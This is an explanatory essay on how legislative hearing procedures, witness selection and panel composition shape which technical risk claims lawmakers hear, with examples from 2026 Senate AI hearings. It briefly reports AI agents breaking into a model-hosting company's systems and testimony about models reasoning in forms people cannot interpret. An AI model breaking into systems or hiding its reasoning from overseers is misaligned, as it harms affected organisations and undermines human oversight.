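# How the format of legislative hearings affects which technical risk claims are heard and believed

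## What happens at a hearing, and what does it mean for a risk claim to arrive intact?

A legislative hearing is a formal session at which a committee of lawmakers takes testimony from witnesses and questions them, usually in public. *Hearings on the Hill*, by the political scientists Ban, Park and You, counts 731,810 witnesses at 74,077 published hearings in the United States Congress from 1961 through 2018, or about ten per hearing. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by the same three researchers, notes that witnesses testify only before committees and never on the floor of the House or Senate. An expert who wants to warn lawmakers about a technology in person and on the record therefore does so under a committee's rules, which affect which warnings lawmakers hear and in what form.

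### The course of a hearing

The chair, the majority-party member who heads the committee, decides whether to hold a hearing and on what subject. Senate staff first write the chair a memorandum on the need for the hearing, the outcome they expect, possible witnesses and "political considerations", according to *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026), a staff checklist from the Congressional Research Service, a nonpartisan advisory office within Congress. A House chair must announce the date, place and subject at least a week ahead, though the Service's *House Rule XI and Committee Rules That Govern Committee Markups and Hearings* (2025) lists ways to shorten the notice.

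The subject of a hearing can limit which risks witnesses are able to raise. In July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out long tasks on their own) run by OpenAI broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On September 30, a Senate subcommittee led by Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, held a hearing titled "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks" (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Rogue AI*, 2026). An expert whose main worry was biased hiring software would have had little to say under that title.

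The chair then invites witnesses by formal letter, although the minority party has a right to call its own witnesses on at least one day. The letter can name the aspects of the subject that the witness should address (Congressional Research Service, *House Committee Hearings*, 2015), so a committee can steer testimony before the witness writes it. Invitees can decline, as Hawley said OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had done (Liu, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, 2026). Committees can issue subpoenas but seldom do so outside investigations.

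The witness then submits written testimony, the full statement that enters the record. Senate witnesses generally file it at least a day before they speak, and committees seldom limit its length, according to the Service's guide to their testimony, also titled *Senate Committee Hearings* (2026). An expert therefore has room to explain methods, ranges and conditions. But aides often summarize the statements and draft questions from them, and a busy senator may know the testimony only through the summary.

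At the hearing, members usually make opening remarks, and each witness gives an oral statement, a spoken summary that usually lasts about five minutes in Congress. Most committees rarely put witnesses under oath at legislative hearings. Members then question the witnesses in rounds. House rules guarantee each member five minutes with each witness. The Senate has no chamber-wide limit, but several of its committees set one. Questioning commonly alternates between the parties in order of seniority, though some committees call on members in the order they arrived.

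Members choose the topics in these rounds, and the answers can be very short. At the September hearing, Senator Ruben Gallego asked how long it would be before AI systems communicated in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. Marius Hobbhahn, who heads the AI safety organization Apollo Research, replied, "Minus 12 months." He then had to explain that researchers had seen such reasoning in an OpenAI model the year before.

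After the hearing, members may send witnesses questions for the record, which the witnesses answer in writing. Senate committees must post a transcript or recording within 21 business days. The official printed transcript takes two months to two years to appear, according to *C-QUERI* (Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar, 2025), a dataset drawn from 16,130 hearings. Liu's news report on the September hearing came out the day after it.

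### Four kinds of hearing

The Congressional Research Service's *Types of Committee Hearings* (2026) sorts hearings by purpose. A legislative hearing gathers information for lawmaking. Political scientists call it a referral hearing if it concerns a specific bill and a non-referral hearing if the committee is exploring an issue without one. An oversight hearing reviews how the executive branch carries out policy. An investigative hearing looks into alleged wrongdoing by officials or private parties, and tends to be more adversarial, with more subpoenas and sworn witnesses. At a confirmation (or nomination) hearing, senators question someone the president has nominated to office.

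The same chamber rules govern all of these, and a single hearing often serves more than one purpose. Hawley used the September hearing to ask whether the law should make AI developers pay for the damage their systems cause, which is a legislative question. Chris Painter, president of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent part of his testimony on how about 700 of OpenAI's 10,000 test agents came to take part in the break-in, which is closer to an investigation. The difference matters to an expert with a forecast because members looking for someone to blame will ask what happened, and a probability about the next five years does not answer that question.

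### Two accounts of what hearings are for

Political scientists disagree about why legislatures have committees, and the disagreement carries over to hearings. Some argue that committees exist to help the legislature learn. *Collective Decision-Making and Standing Committees* (Gilligan and Krehbiel 1987) presents a formal model of this idea. At the start, no one knows exactly what a policy will do, but a committee can spend resources to find out. The committee then proposes a bill to the full chamber, which knows whether the committee investigated but not what it found.

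How much a committee studies an issue and shares what it learns depends on the rules for amendments. If the chamber can rewrite the bill at will, a committee whose aims differ from the chamber's has a reason to be vague about what it knows. It also gains little from studying the issue, so it often doesn't. If the chamber must accept or reject the bill as written, the committee gains more from study and its proposal reveals more. The chamber can therefore benefit from giving up its power to amend, as long as the committee's preferences are not extremely far from its own and study does not take too many resources. Krehbiel's *Information and Legislative Organization* extended the argument to the make-up of committees.

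A hearing can inform the rest of the chamber even if it teaches the committee nothing. Diermeier and Feddersen (1998) argue this in *Information and Congressional Hearings*, while accepting that committee members rarely look persuaded by witnesses. Because hearings take resources, the decision to hold one reveals something about what the committee knows. In their model, even a committee with extreme views can pass on useful information this way. This is the strongest version of the informational account, since it holds even when committee members appear unmoved.

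The early weeks of COVID-19 are fairly consistent with the idea that legislators hold hearings to learn. Ban and colleagues found five hearings that mentioned the coronavirus in January 2020 and thirty-nine in February. Lamar Alexander, the chairman of the Senate health committee, said when opening another on March 3 that his one goal was "accurate information". He also said he believed that most Americans were at low risk. The increase in hearings alone cannot show whether legislators wanted to learn or to be seen acting.

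In the rival account, Cox and McCubbins's *Legislative Leviathan* describes the majority party as a "legislative cartel" that takes over the House's power to make rules and uses it to stack the committee system in its own favor. Once the party has set the committees' jurisdictions, allocated their resources and assigned their members, the system can run on "automatic pilot", preserving much of the party's advantage without daily effort. In a later book, Cox and McCubbins argue that the majority has controlled the House agenda in this way since 1890, chiefly to keep bills it dislikes from reaching the floor.

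They write about the agenda rather than hearings, but their argument extends easily to hearings. A majority-party chair picks the topic and has final say over most witnesses, so a hearing is a good place to make the party's case in public but not to look for facts that would hurt it. *A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings* includes this in a model where a committee gains politically from posturing, which it does by inviting an advocate as a witness. Individual members can also use their turns to send a political message instead of seeking information, which political scientists call grandstanding. Rudra and colleagues give the example "Isn't it true that your agency failed to act?", which is an accusation phrased as a question.

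The wording of a question at a hearing indicates the questioner's party, but only weakly. Rudra and colleagues trained a program to guess the party from the words of the question alone. It was right 59% of the time, 8 points better than always guessing the more common party. In some committees it did barely better than chance, and in others it passed 70%. A program that reads only wording will, however, miss a partisan purpose behind a neutral question. Eldes, Fong and Lowande, in *Information and Confrontation in Legislative Oversight*, used the judgments of congressional staff to rate exchanges at oversight hearings separately for information and for confrontation. Members of the president's party were less confrontational but drew out no more and no less information, so hostile questioning does not necessarily reduce the information a hearing produces.

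Both accounts can be true of the same hearing, which is roughly what Ban and colleagues argue. For an expert, the difference matters because it affects what a member will do with a figure such as "about 10%". A member who wants to learn has a reason to keep it, while one with a message to send will keep it only if it helps that message.

### Risk claims, hedges and calibration

A technical risk claim is a statement, based on specialist knowledge, about how likely or severe a harm from a technology is. Kurt Gaudette of Dragos, an industrial cybersecurity firm, made one when he told senators that AI was "lowering the barrier to entry" for attacks on industrial control systems. Much expert testimony serves other purposes. Painter's account of the break-in was a report of past events, and Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown, was giving legal advice when he urged lawmakers to consider strict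 liability for some harms by AI agents.

A hedge is a word or figure that states the limits of a claim, such as "may", "in some tests" or "about 10%". Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, used several when he told the subcommittee how soon companies might automate AI research. "I personally would guess about 50% chance by end of 2028," he said, in the five-minute talk he published as *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*. "Personally" marks the estimate as his own, and "guess" and "about" show that it is imprecise. The 50% is also a hedge, and the most useful one, because "could" alone might mean a chance of one in a thousand or nine in ten.

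Calibration is the match between stated confidence and how often claims made with that confidence prove true. If an expert is well calibrated, about 70% of the claims they give a 70% chance will prove true. Calibration is a property of many claims taken together, so if a single event given a 10% chance doesn't happen, that is almost no evidence for or against the 10%.

A hearing's format can affect whether anyone voices a claim, whether listeners correctly understand how confident the expert is in it, and whether they believe it. A scientist whom no committee invites, for example, cannot voice a claim there. A claim arrives intact when listeners understand the same harm, probability, period and conditions that the expert had in mind, whether or not they accept it. One senator may understand an expert's 10% estimate exactly as the expert meant it and reject it, perhaps for good reasons, while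 another firmly believes a version that the expert never stated.

### An invented claim, step by step

Suppose an engineer testifies before a Senate committee about the risk that an AI-directed attack will cut off a large American city's water for more than a day. She estimates about a 10% chance of this happening within five years, if current trends hold.

| Step | Invented wording | What has dropped out |
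|---|---|---|
| Written testimony | "About a 10% chance within five years, if current trends hold. Our twelve specialists ranged from 2% to 30%." | Nothing |
| Oral statement | "There is about a 10% chance of this within five years." | The condition and the range |
| Answer to a senator who asks whether it could happen, yes or no | "Yes, Senator, it could." | The probability and the period |
| The senator's later restatement | "Experts told us that AI is going to shut off our water." | Every remaining hedge; one witness has also become "experts" |

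The oral statement leaves out the condition on the engineer's 10% estimate, which applies only if current trends hold. Suppose she thinks there is a 60% chance that they will, and that the risk is 2% if they do not. Her overall estimate is then 0.6 × 10% + 0.4 × 2%, or 6.8%, but listeners who never heard the condition will take it to be 10%.

Her answer to the yes-or-no question is true, but it leaves out more of the claim than the oral statement did. The period matters as much as the probability. If the risk is steady, 10% over five years is about 2% a year, or about 34% over twenty years. A listener who hears only "it could" might assume any of these figures, or a different one.

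The senator's restatement turns a well-calibrated claim into a badly calibrated one. If the engineer made twenty separate claims like this, each at 10%, and about two came true, her record would be excellent. A senator who announced all twenty as certainties would be wrong about eighteen times, and the public might well blame the experts. A senator who opposes regulation could distort the claim in the other direction by saying that the witness "admits a 90% chance that nothing will happen", when her 90% covers only one kind of attack over five years. Either distortion changes how much spending on prevention seems justified. If the outage would cost $10 billion, a 10% risk justifies spending up to about $1 billion to remove it, on a plain expected-cost view. Certainty would justify up to $10 billion, and zero risk would justify nothing.

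The engineer has few ways to repair the damage afterwards. At least in the House, she can't do it by editing the transcript, because *House Committee Hearings* (2015), the Service's guide to witness testimony, notes that speakers may make only technical, grammatical and typographical corrections. She can restore the condition in her reply to a question for the record, if a member sends her one. Her written testimony still has the condition and the range, but the committee will probably print it some months after the senator's version has gone around, in the same volume as the answer that left them out.

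## Who chooses the witnesses, and which kinds of knowledge does the choice admit?

A committee had invited the hypothetical engineer to testify, which never happens to most people who know something about water systems. Nobody has a right to testify. An expert needs an invitation or, rarely, a subpoena, and the chair usually decides who gets one. A hearing's format therefore starts to affect risk claims before anyone speaks, when the chair and a few aides draw up the witness list.

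### The chair's list and the minority's day

Committee staff look for possible witnesses and often interview them before inviting them, according to the Congressional Research Service. The committee therefore often has a fair idea of what witnesses will say before it agrees to hear them. Other majority members can suggest names, but Ban and colleagues describe the chair as the gatekeeper who decides the final list. Some chairs try to include every reasonable point of view and others want only one, and House rules allow both.

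Since 1970, the minority party on a committee has had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of a hearing. In the House, most of the committee's minority members must ask the chair for that day before the hearings end. More typically, they work informally with the majority to get their witnesses invited. This probably works better for them, since reporters and majority members can easily skip a separate day, but the right gives the minority something to bargain with.

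The minority can request a hearing day for its own witnesses, but it can't compel them to attend. A subpoena requires a committee vote, or the chair's decision where the committee has delegated the power, and the minority controls neither. On June 4, 2026, a House subcommittee held a hearing on AI and cybersecurity. The House Homeland Security Committee's official notice, *The AI Security Landscape*, lists witnesses from Google, the security firm Corridor and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In a statement that day, House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) thanked the witnesses and asked for a hearing soon with officials from CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, whom they could not subpoena on their own.

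### Who has testified since 1960

The best evidence on who gets invited is Ban and colleagues' dataset of 755,540 witnesses at 74,082 hearings from 1960 to 2018. (The total is higher than in their *Hearings on the Hill*, apparently because it includes 23,519 people whose affiliation they couldn't establish.) They sorted the witnesses with known affiliations into 18 types by employer or organization. Federal officials were by far the largest group, at 25%. Corporations supplied 8.9%, and think tanks and universities together 8.5%, so committees heard about three federal officials for every researcher.

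The mix of witnesses varies by committee. Officials dominate at Armed Services and Foreign Affairs in the House, while businesses have a larger presence at Agriculture, Banking, and Energy and Commerce. Legislators might therefore hear the same warning about AI alongside testimony from quite different witnesses, depending on the committee.

Committees also hear far fewer witnesses than they used to. House committees heard 29,665 witnesses in 1977–78, and the Senate peaked at 17,027 a few years earlier. By the end of the series, the numbers were about a fifth as large. Missing hearings from 2017 and 2018 exaggerate the drop a little, but Rackey, Bell and Kosar found a similar decline in a separate count that stops in 2016. Writing for Good Authority, a political science site for general readers, they reported an average of 17.1 witnesses per House hearing in 1977–78 and 4.2 in 2015–16.

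Ban and colleagues suggest several causes, including a 1995 reform that cut the number of subcommittees, the growing power of party leaders and the time members spend raising money. Rackey and colleagues add that people have become reluctant to appear. "Nobody wants to testify anymore," a former House subcommittee policy director told them. But the director was talking about Cabinet secretaries and their deputies, and professors who want to warn of a risk may feel differently.

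Smaller panels make a committee less likely to hear from any researcher. If each witness had an independent 8.5% chance of being a researcher, a hearing with 17 witnesses would include at least one about 78% of the time, and a hearing with four about 30% of the time. The real drop is probably smaller, because chairs don't choose witnesses at random and the share of researchers has risen gradually over the decades. A small panel also leaves each expert more time to speak. In House transcripts from 1997 to 2016, each additional witness at a hearing was associated with about 29 fewer words per witness.

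### Which witnesses supply analysis

A witness's affiliation only roughly indicates what they will contribute. To compare the testimony itself, Ban and colleagues used political scientist Kevin Esterling's concept of analytical information, which means falsifiable statements about a policy, as opposed to anecdotes or personal experience. For example, "This rule would cut outages by a fifth" is analytical because someone could check it, while "My town lost its water for three days" is personal experience, though it may well move a committee more.

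They measured it as the proportion of each witness's words in the House transcripts that matched a list of 134 items, mostly word stems such as "estim", "percent", "cost", "evid" and "risk". Federal officials and researchers had the highest proportions, and private citizens and representatives of religious bodies had the lowest. The gap between officials and citizens was 1.7 percentage points, or about 32 words in testimony of average length (about 1,900 words).

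To check the measure, two students compared 1,000 pairs of paragraphs and chose the more analytical one in each. The ranking from their choices correlated at 0.6 with the word count. This correlation is strong enough to compare large groups of witnesses, but not to judge a single statement. One of the highest-scoring statements was an unfinished question about whether a member meant "higher costs overall".

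More seriously for risk claims, the measure does not assess accuracy. A witness who puts a risk at 90% scores the same as one who puts it at 9%, even if the first estimate is far too high. The measure also misses most hedges, since "may", "could", "about" and "guess" are not on the list. Kokotajlo's "about 50% chance by end of 2028" contains only one listed item, the percent sign. So the finding that officials and researchers are the most analytical witnesses means that they talk most about evidence, costs and quantities. They may or may not be better calibrated than other witnesses.

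Officials and researchers also know different things. Ban and colleagues found that at health hearings, officials spoke mainly about medical practice and how government programs were running, while researchers devoted the largest share of their statements to research. A committee that replaces one group with the other may hear as much analysis but miss what the first group knows.

### When there is a bill, and when another party holds the White House

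The mix of witnesses varies fairly regularly with whether the hearing concerns a specific bill and whether the president's party controls the House. The first column of figures in this table covers all hearings in both chambers. The other two are estimates by Ban and colleagues for House legislative hearings, adjusted for committee, topic and several other factors.

| Affiliation | Share of witnesses, 1960–2018 | Change when there is a bill (percentage points) | Change under divided government (percentage points) |
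|---|---|---|---|
| Federal officials | 25.0% | −7.6 | −2.6 |
| State and local government | 10.6% | −1.2 | No clear change |
| Congress itself | 9.8% | +6.2 | +1.0 |
| Membership associations | 9.4% | +3.1 | No clear change |
| Corporations | 8.9% | −1.6 | No clear change |
| Think tanks and universities | 8.5% | −1.9 | +2.2 |
| Trade associations | 6.5% | +1.9 | No clear change |
| Labor unions | 2.3% | +0.6 | −0.4 |

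Hearings on a specific bill, called referral hearings, have about two more witnesses than non-referral hearings and a wider range of affiliations. But officials and researchers, the two most analytical groups, each lose about a fifth of their usual share. Ban and colleagues attribute this to what the chair wants from the hearing. Before there is a bill, the chair has no public position to defend and is free to learn. Once there is a bill, the committee wants to know who supports it, who will oppose it and how a vote might hurt members politically, and a trade association or a union can answer those questions better than a professor.

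This is plausible, but the chair's motives are inferred from the witness list. Groups that a bill would affect also have more reason to ask to testify once the bill exists, which would produce some of the same pattern whatever the chair wanted. In either case, the change comes from which types of witness testify, because a given type used nearly the same proportion of analytical words with or without a bill. An expert with an unfamiliar risk to describe therefore has a better chance of being invited early, before there is a bill that the warning could change directly.

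Under divided government, here meaning that the president's party does not control the House, the share of officials falls by 2.6 percentage points and the share of researchers rises by about 2. Majority members apparently don't want to give a platform to an administration they oppose. The estimates imply that the officials' share falls by about 2.9 points on the subjects the president talks about most and 1.3 points on the rest. The change is not large, since officials average 35% of witnesses at these hearings, but it means party conflict affects which experts a committee hears even on technical matters. Which party holds the House seems to matter less. Democratic majorities invite more union witnesses and fewer trade associations, with no clear difference for officials or researchers.

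Averages like these don't predict a particular hearing very well. In June 2026 Republicans held both the House and the White House, which should favor officials as witnesses, yet Democrats were still asking for someone from CISA to testify. The data also end in 2018, four years before the release of ChatGPT. During the period they cover, Congress closed its Office of Technology Assessment, and the committees that had relied on it most then invited fewer researchers.

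### New subjects favor academics

A committee facing an unfamiliar technology may have few people to call. Dye argues in *Academic Utilization and Issue Novelty* that professors have an advantage at this stage. Universities reward original research whether or not any politician wants it, so some professor has often studied a problem before it reaches Congress. Think tanks have donors who want to see influence, and agencies have budgets to protect, so both tend to wait until lawmakers are interested. Once they catch up, they can offer busy staff work that is shorter and easier to use than academic research.

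Dye tested this on summaries of about 60,000 hearings from 1969 to 2021, comparing each with earlier summaries on the same broad topic. One measure counted words that had never appeared before, another recorded how often the summary's words had appeared in the past, and a third used a language model to estimate how far the summary's meaning was from that of hearings in the previous ten years. On all three measures, professors from research universities made up a larger share of witnesses when the subject was newer. Witnesses from think tanks and federal agencies made up a smaller share, so committees were not simply calling more experts of every kind.

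Dye estimates that moving from a fairly familiar subject to a fairly unfamiliar one adds about six percentage points to the academic share of witnesses, but this appears to be a prediction for science hearings at the House Science Committee. Across all hearings, such professors filled only about 4% of witness places (they appeared at 21% of hearings and filled 18% of the places when they did). From that base, the same coefficient implies a rise of only one or two points.

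Dye's explanation is also harder to establish than the pattern. The data show who testified but not who else had the relevant knowledge. The chair has often not yet taken a side on a new subject, and so may be more willing to risk calling a witness whose conclusions are hard to predict. Dye controls for whether the hearing concerned a bill, which weakens this alternative explanation but doesn't rule it out.

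### When a committee prefers an advocate

Records of past hearings, however they are coded, leave out the hearings that a chair decided not to hold. Park, who co-wrote the witness study, avoided this problem in *A Lab Experiment on Committee Hearings* by having participants play a game for money.

In the game, a prize worth 100 points is equally likely to be in either of two boxes, and a decision-maker has to open one. Before that, a two-member committee can hold a hearing, but each member loses 20 points if it does. The chair decides whether to hold the hearing and invites two witnesses. The other member, who represents the minority, invites one. Red witnesses always name the first box and Blue witnesses always name the second, wherever the prize is. Green witnesses name the correct box 80% of the time. Everyone knows which kind of witness is speaking.

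One Green witness raises the chance of finding the prize from 50% to 80%. A second does not raise it further, because the decision-maker follows the first witness's advice if the two agree and has to guess if they disagree. A third raises the chance to 89.6%, because a majority of three is right more often than a single witness.

Committee members can also earn points by inviting an advocate for their own side, a Red witness for the chair or a Blue one for the minority. These points represent the political benefit of a witness who tells the public what the member wants it to hear. Suppose an advocate earns 20 points. If members gain from a prize in either box, the first Green witness is worth 30 points (30% of 100) to each of them, so one of them still does better by inviting a Green witness. But if each member gains only from a prize in his or her favorite box, the Green witness is worth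 half that, 15 points, and the advocate is the better choice.

Park had 135 students play 40 rounds each, in five versions.

| Points per advocate | Do the members disagree? | Decision-maker | Hearings held | Green witnesses invited, out of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | Neutral | 94% | 2.99 |
| 20 | No | Neutral | 97% | 1.15 |
| 20 | Completely | Neutral | 98% | 0.40 |
| 10 | Completely | Neutral | 73% | 0.70 |
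| 10 | Completely | On the chair's side | 25% | 0.17 |

The reward for advocates, without any disagreement between members, caused the largest drop, from almost three informative witnesses to about one. These members held just as many hearings as before. Disagreement seems to have reduced the number of informative witnesses further, although that result falls just short of significance when Park compares whole sessions (p = 0.055). Halving the reward while the members still disagreed made no clear difference to the number of Green witnesses. When the decision-maker already favored the chair's box, most chairs did not hold a hearing.

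The chair usually invited the informative witness when the decision-maker was neutral, but the minority member did so when the decision-maker already sided with the chair. The minority member then had little to lose and perhaps hoped to change the decision-maker's mind. Park concludes that the majority is more likely to supply good information on new and technical subjects, and the minority on old subjects on which the parties have fixed positions. If AI becomes one of those older subjects, the minority's power to call witnesses will matter more.

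The participants were students playing for about $15, and politicians may not behave like them, though Park argues that politicians would calculate more carefully and show the effects more strongly. A bigger problem is that witnesses at a real hearing don't carry labels like the green one in the game. The chief scientist of an AI company, for example, may be both the best-informed person available and an advocate. The witnesses in the game also never mentioned their 20% error rate, so the experiment doesn't show whether a chair would pass over an expert for hedging too much.

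### Who testified about AI in 2023 and 2024

AI was still a new subject for Congress when a Senate Judiciary subcommittee held six hearings under the title "Oversight of AI" in 2023 and 2024. Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, analyzed all six, about 15 hours of recordings. Leach writes that industry representatives made up ten of the sixteen participants, but the paper's own appendix names 21 witnesses. Sorted by the labels in that appendix, they fall into these groups:

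| Leach's label | Number | Witnesses |
|---|---|---|
| Technology industry only | 8 | Altman (OpenAI), Amodei (Anthropic), Montgomery (IBM), Dally (NVIDIA), Smith (Microsoft), Ahmed (Resemble AI), Colman (Reality Defender), Gupta (Deep Media) |
| Technology industry and research | 3 | Marcus, Bengio, Mitchell |
| Formerly technology industry | 2 | Toner, Saunders |
| Academia, with no industry label | 4 | Russell, Hartzog, Jarvis, Harris |
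| Media companies and associations | 3 | Coffey, LeGeyt, Lynch |
| State government | 1 | Scanlan |

Eight of the 21 (38%) were current technology executives. Adding the three researchers with an industry label brings the share to 52%, and adding the two people Leach labels as formerly in the industry brings it to 62%, almost exactly the proportion in "ten of sixteen". Leach's description of the participants as "overwhelmingly" from the technology industry therefore depends on counting people such as William Saunders, who had left OpenAI and appeared at a hearing titled "Insiders' Perspectives". Former employees may know what current ones know but have different reasons for speaking.

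Even on the narrowest count, the list differs from the historical average, in which corporations supplied 8.9% of witnesses from 1960 to 2018. Seven of the 21 witnesses, or a third, have some academic label, compared with 8.5% for think tanks and universities in the older data. None was a federal official, though a typical group that size would have included about five. The only government witness was David Scanlan, New Hampshire's secretary of state, who testified at the hearing on election deepfakes. The large number of academics and the absence of federal agencies match what Dye's argument would predict for a new subject, but six hearings before one subcommittee are weak evidence for it.

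The absence of officials matters because the main alternative to the companies' technical knowledge was then a handful of academics. A senator who wanted to know how a model behaved before its release could ask the company that built it or someone who had worked there. Leach found that senators tended to drop the witnesses' caveats, and also argues that the industry's account of AI obscured present harms such as automated scams and environmental damage.

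The witness list is consistent with that argument, but affiliation is a poor guide to what a witness will claim. Stuart Russell, a Berkeley professor with no industry label, gave the largest estimate of AI's benefits, at least $14 quadrillion. Altman told the senators that his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Organizations of the same type also often disagree, which is why Ban and colleagues do not use affiliation as a proxy for ideology.

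Within the series, the witnesses changed with the topic. The hearing on the future of journalism heard from two media associations, the head of Condé Nast and a journalism professor. The one on election deepfakes heard from Scanlan and the heads of three companies that make or detect synthetic media. People who know about a subject should testify on it, but choosing witnesses by topic becomes a problem for risk claims when the topic already implies a view of how dangerous the technology is.

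### Two hearings with different titles

Two Senate hearings in 2026 came close to that. Republicans chaired both, so party can't explain the contrast between them.

On March 3, 2026, Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina chaired a Commerce subcommittee hearing called "Less Hype, More Help: AI That Improves Safety, Productivity, and Care". The Senate Commerce Committee said in *Senator Budd Announces Subcommittee Hearing on March 3rd* (2026) that the witnesses would "highlight real-world AI success stories". Three of the four came from companies that sell AI products: Demetri Giannikopoulos of Rad AI, which makes software for radiologists, Brittany Ng of Siemens Digital Industries Software, and Damion Shelton of Agility Robotics. The fourth was Mark Muro of the Brookings Institution, a think tank. In his opening remarks, published by the committee, Budd said that AI would "undoubtedly" improve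 Americans' quality of life significantly.

Hawley's "Rogue AI" hearing followed on September 30. Three of its five witnesses work full time on how AI might go wrong, namely Chris Painter of METR, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research and Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project. The others were Ohm, the law professor, and Gaudette of Dragos. Hawley had made up his mind about part of the subject well before they spoke. Solender and Curi (2026) reported in *Scoop* on September 10 that he was investigating OpenAI over the break-in at Hugging Face. Kapko (2026) reported the same day in *Hawley probes OpenAI over Hugging Face breach* that he had called its leaders' decisions "reckless".

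Nobody testified at both hearings, and neither had a witness from a federal agency. Budd's panel had no one from an organization that tests AI models for dangerous behavior. Hawley's had no one from a company that builds the most advanced models, although Hawley said Altman had declined an invitation. Even if every witness had been perfectly calibrated, a senator who attended only one hearing would have come away with a lopsided idea of what AI experts worry about.

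A chair picks both a hearing's title and its witnesses, so the titles did not cause the guest lists. Events affect both choices. The Hugging Face break-in happened in July, between the two hearings, so witnesses at a March hearing on rogue agents would have had much less to discuss. But a chair has usually settled a hearing's purpose before inviting experts, and experts are most likely to be invited if they have something to say that fits it.

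Witnesses who fit a hearing's theme can still make claims that complicate it. Gaudette told Hawley's subcommittee that AI was not necessarily inventing new ways to attack industrial systems. According to Liu, he described an AI-directed attack on a water utility in Monterrey, Mexico, that failed because the utility had changed its default passwords. At Budd's hearing, Shelton warned of security flaws in Chinese humanoid robots, according to Legis1's news report *Senate Commerce Panel Pitches AI as Economic Engine, Not Existential Threat* (2026). This was a technical risk claim, but it did not hurt his own company's products. Giannikopoulos also made a risk claim, that diagnostic errors kill or permanently disable about 800,000 Americans a year, but the risk he described came from medicine without AI.

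The only outsider on a panel is not necessarily its skeptic. Muro came from outside the industry, but he reported no risks. Legis1 describes him as pushing back on the optimism, but his complaint was about research funding. He said the United States had fallen short of a goal to double its funding for AI research, and he wanted federal support for regional AI clusters. In his written statement, Muro (2026) thanked the senators for the chance to discuss how to "maximize and sustain" the value of the AI sector.

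People the chair does not invite to testify can submit written comments. The day before Budd's hearing, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, sent the committee comments urging formal safety standards. Because the group had no one on the panel, senators who doubted the comments or wanted to hear more could not question it at the hearing.

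## How does a panel of witnesses represent disagreement among experts?

Even a chair who wants to show a committee what experts think has few witnesses to do it with. House hearings averaged about four witnesses in 2015–16, and if each takes one of two sides, a panel of four can split only 4–0, 3–1 or 2–2. Suppose 95% of the experts on some question hold one view and 5% hold another. Matching that split exactly would take twenty witnesses, nineteen of them on the same side. With four witnesses, a 3–1 panel makes the minority look five times its real size, and a 2–2 panel makes it look ten times its real size. A 4–0 panel is the closest match, but it suggests that nobody disagrees.

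Critics of journalism call the 2–2 version false balance, meaning that two sides get equal room when nearly all experts are on one of them. The opposite failure is a one-sided panel that hides a real dispute. This can happen unintentionally, as the table shows for a chair who picks four experts at random.

| True split among experts | No witness from the minority | One | Two | Three or four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
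| 95–5 | 81% | 17% | 1% | Under 0.1% |
| 80–20 | 41% | 41% | 15% | 3% |
| 60–40 | 13% | 35% | 35% | 18% |

If 95% of experts held one view and 5% held another, a panel of four witnesses drawn at random would split evenly in about one hearing in 74, so when such a panel appears, somebody has probably arranged it. But if experts were divided 80–20, a random panel of four would leave out the minority 41% of the time. A senator therefore can't work out what experts think from the panel alone.

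### Scoring hearings by their words

The political scientist Maya Kornberg tried to measure how one-sided hearings are. In an article for Good Authority, she described analyzing 678 testimonies from 120 hearings held in 2015–16 by the Senate Foreign Relations and Commerce committees and the House Agriculture and Science committees. Using a dictionary of positive and negative words, she counted a testimony as positive if it had more positive words than negative ones. A hearing's score was the share of its testimonies that were positive, so 0.5 meant an even split and 1 meant that all were positive. The average score was 0.84. Foreign Relations came closest to balance, and House Agriculture was the most lopsided.

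Kornberg concludes that panels leaned toward supporting a policy but that at least some witnesses opposed it. The average score of 0.84 doesn't show that this was true of a typical hearing. The average would be the same if 68% of hearings scored 1, meaning they had no opposing witnesses, and the rest scored 0.5.

A bigger problem is that positive words don't show a witness's position. The method may count a witness who supports a bill against AI-directed attacks as negative for talking about "attacks", "failures" and "harm", and an opponent of the same bill as positive for praising the industry's "success". Witnesses also tend to begin by thanking the committee, which could raise everyone's score. The method also treats 0.5 as perfect balance, but when experts are divided 95–5 on a question, a score of 0.5 could itself be a sign of false balance.

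Kornberg also scored how formal and logical the witnesses' language was. The witnesses averaged about 94 out of 100, slightly above *New York Times* articles and far above the 19 for ordinary speech. If nearly all witnesses sound this analytical, their style won't help a lawmaker tell a mainstream expert from an outlier.

Her interviews with 50 lawmakers, witnesses and staff are more useful here. Interviewees distinguished "educational" hearings, with nonpartisan experts on technical subjects, from "theatrical" ones, such as a House Science Committee hearing on climate change whose witnesses were publicly known as skeptics. Anyone who knew the field could have seen that this panel was one-sided, whatever the ratio of positive to negative words.

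### The record of climate hearings

Climate change offers the longest record for comparing panels with expert opinion, because scientists' views on it are unusually well documented. *Defeating Kyoto* (McCright and Dunlap, 2003) examined 287 testimonies at 37 hearings on global warming from 1990 to 1997. Five prominent skeptics testified 13 times in total, while "conventional" natural scientists, defined as those who were neither administrators nor representatives of industry or environmental groups, testified 80 times.

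A committee can create false balance mainly by inviting fewer conventional scientists. In 1992, conventional scientists testified 34 times and skeptics twice. From 1995, after Republicans had won control of Congress, the two groups testified about equally often. Skeptics had not become much more common, with seven testimonies in the first five years of the period and six in the last three. But conventional scientists testified far less often, and in 1997 each group testified once.

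McCright and Dunlap sorted these witnesses by who they were rather than by what they said. Liu, Vedlitz and colleagues coded the content of 1,350 testimonies at 253 hearings from 1969 to 2007 and found much less division (*Scientists’ views and positions on global warming and climate change*, 2015). Of the 281 testimonies in which scientists took a position on whether humans were at least partly causing climate change, 78% said yes, 19% were unsure and 3% said no. Under Republican Congresses, 76% said yes and 8% said no. Liu and colleagues conclude that divided testimony cannot explain why lawmakers disagreed about the science.

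The average of 39 years of testimony does not show what a member of Congress hears, because each member hears particular panels, and some of those could be evenly split even if the total is not. 63% of the scientists' testimonies took no position on the cause of climate change. If three scientists discuss only sea levels and a fourth denies that humans affect the climate, the denial is the only view on the cause that members hear.

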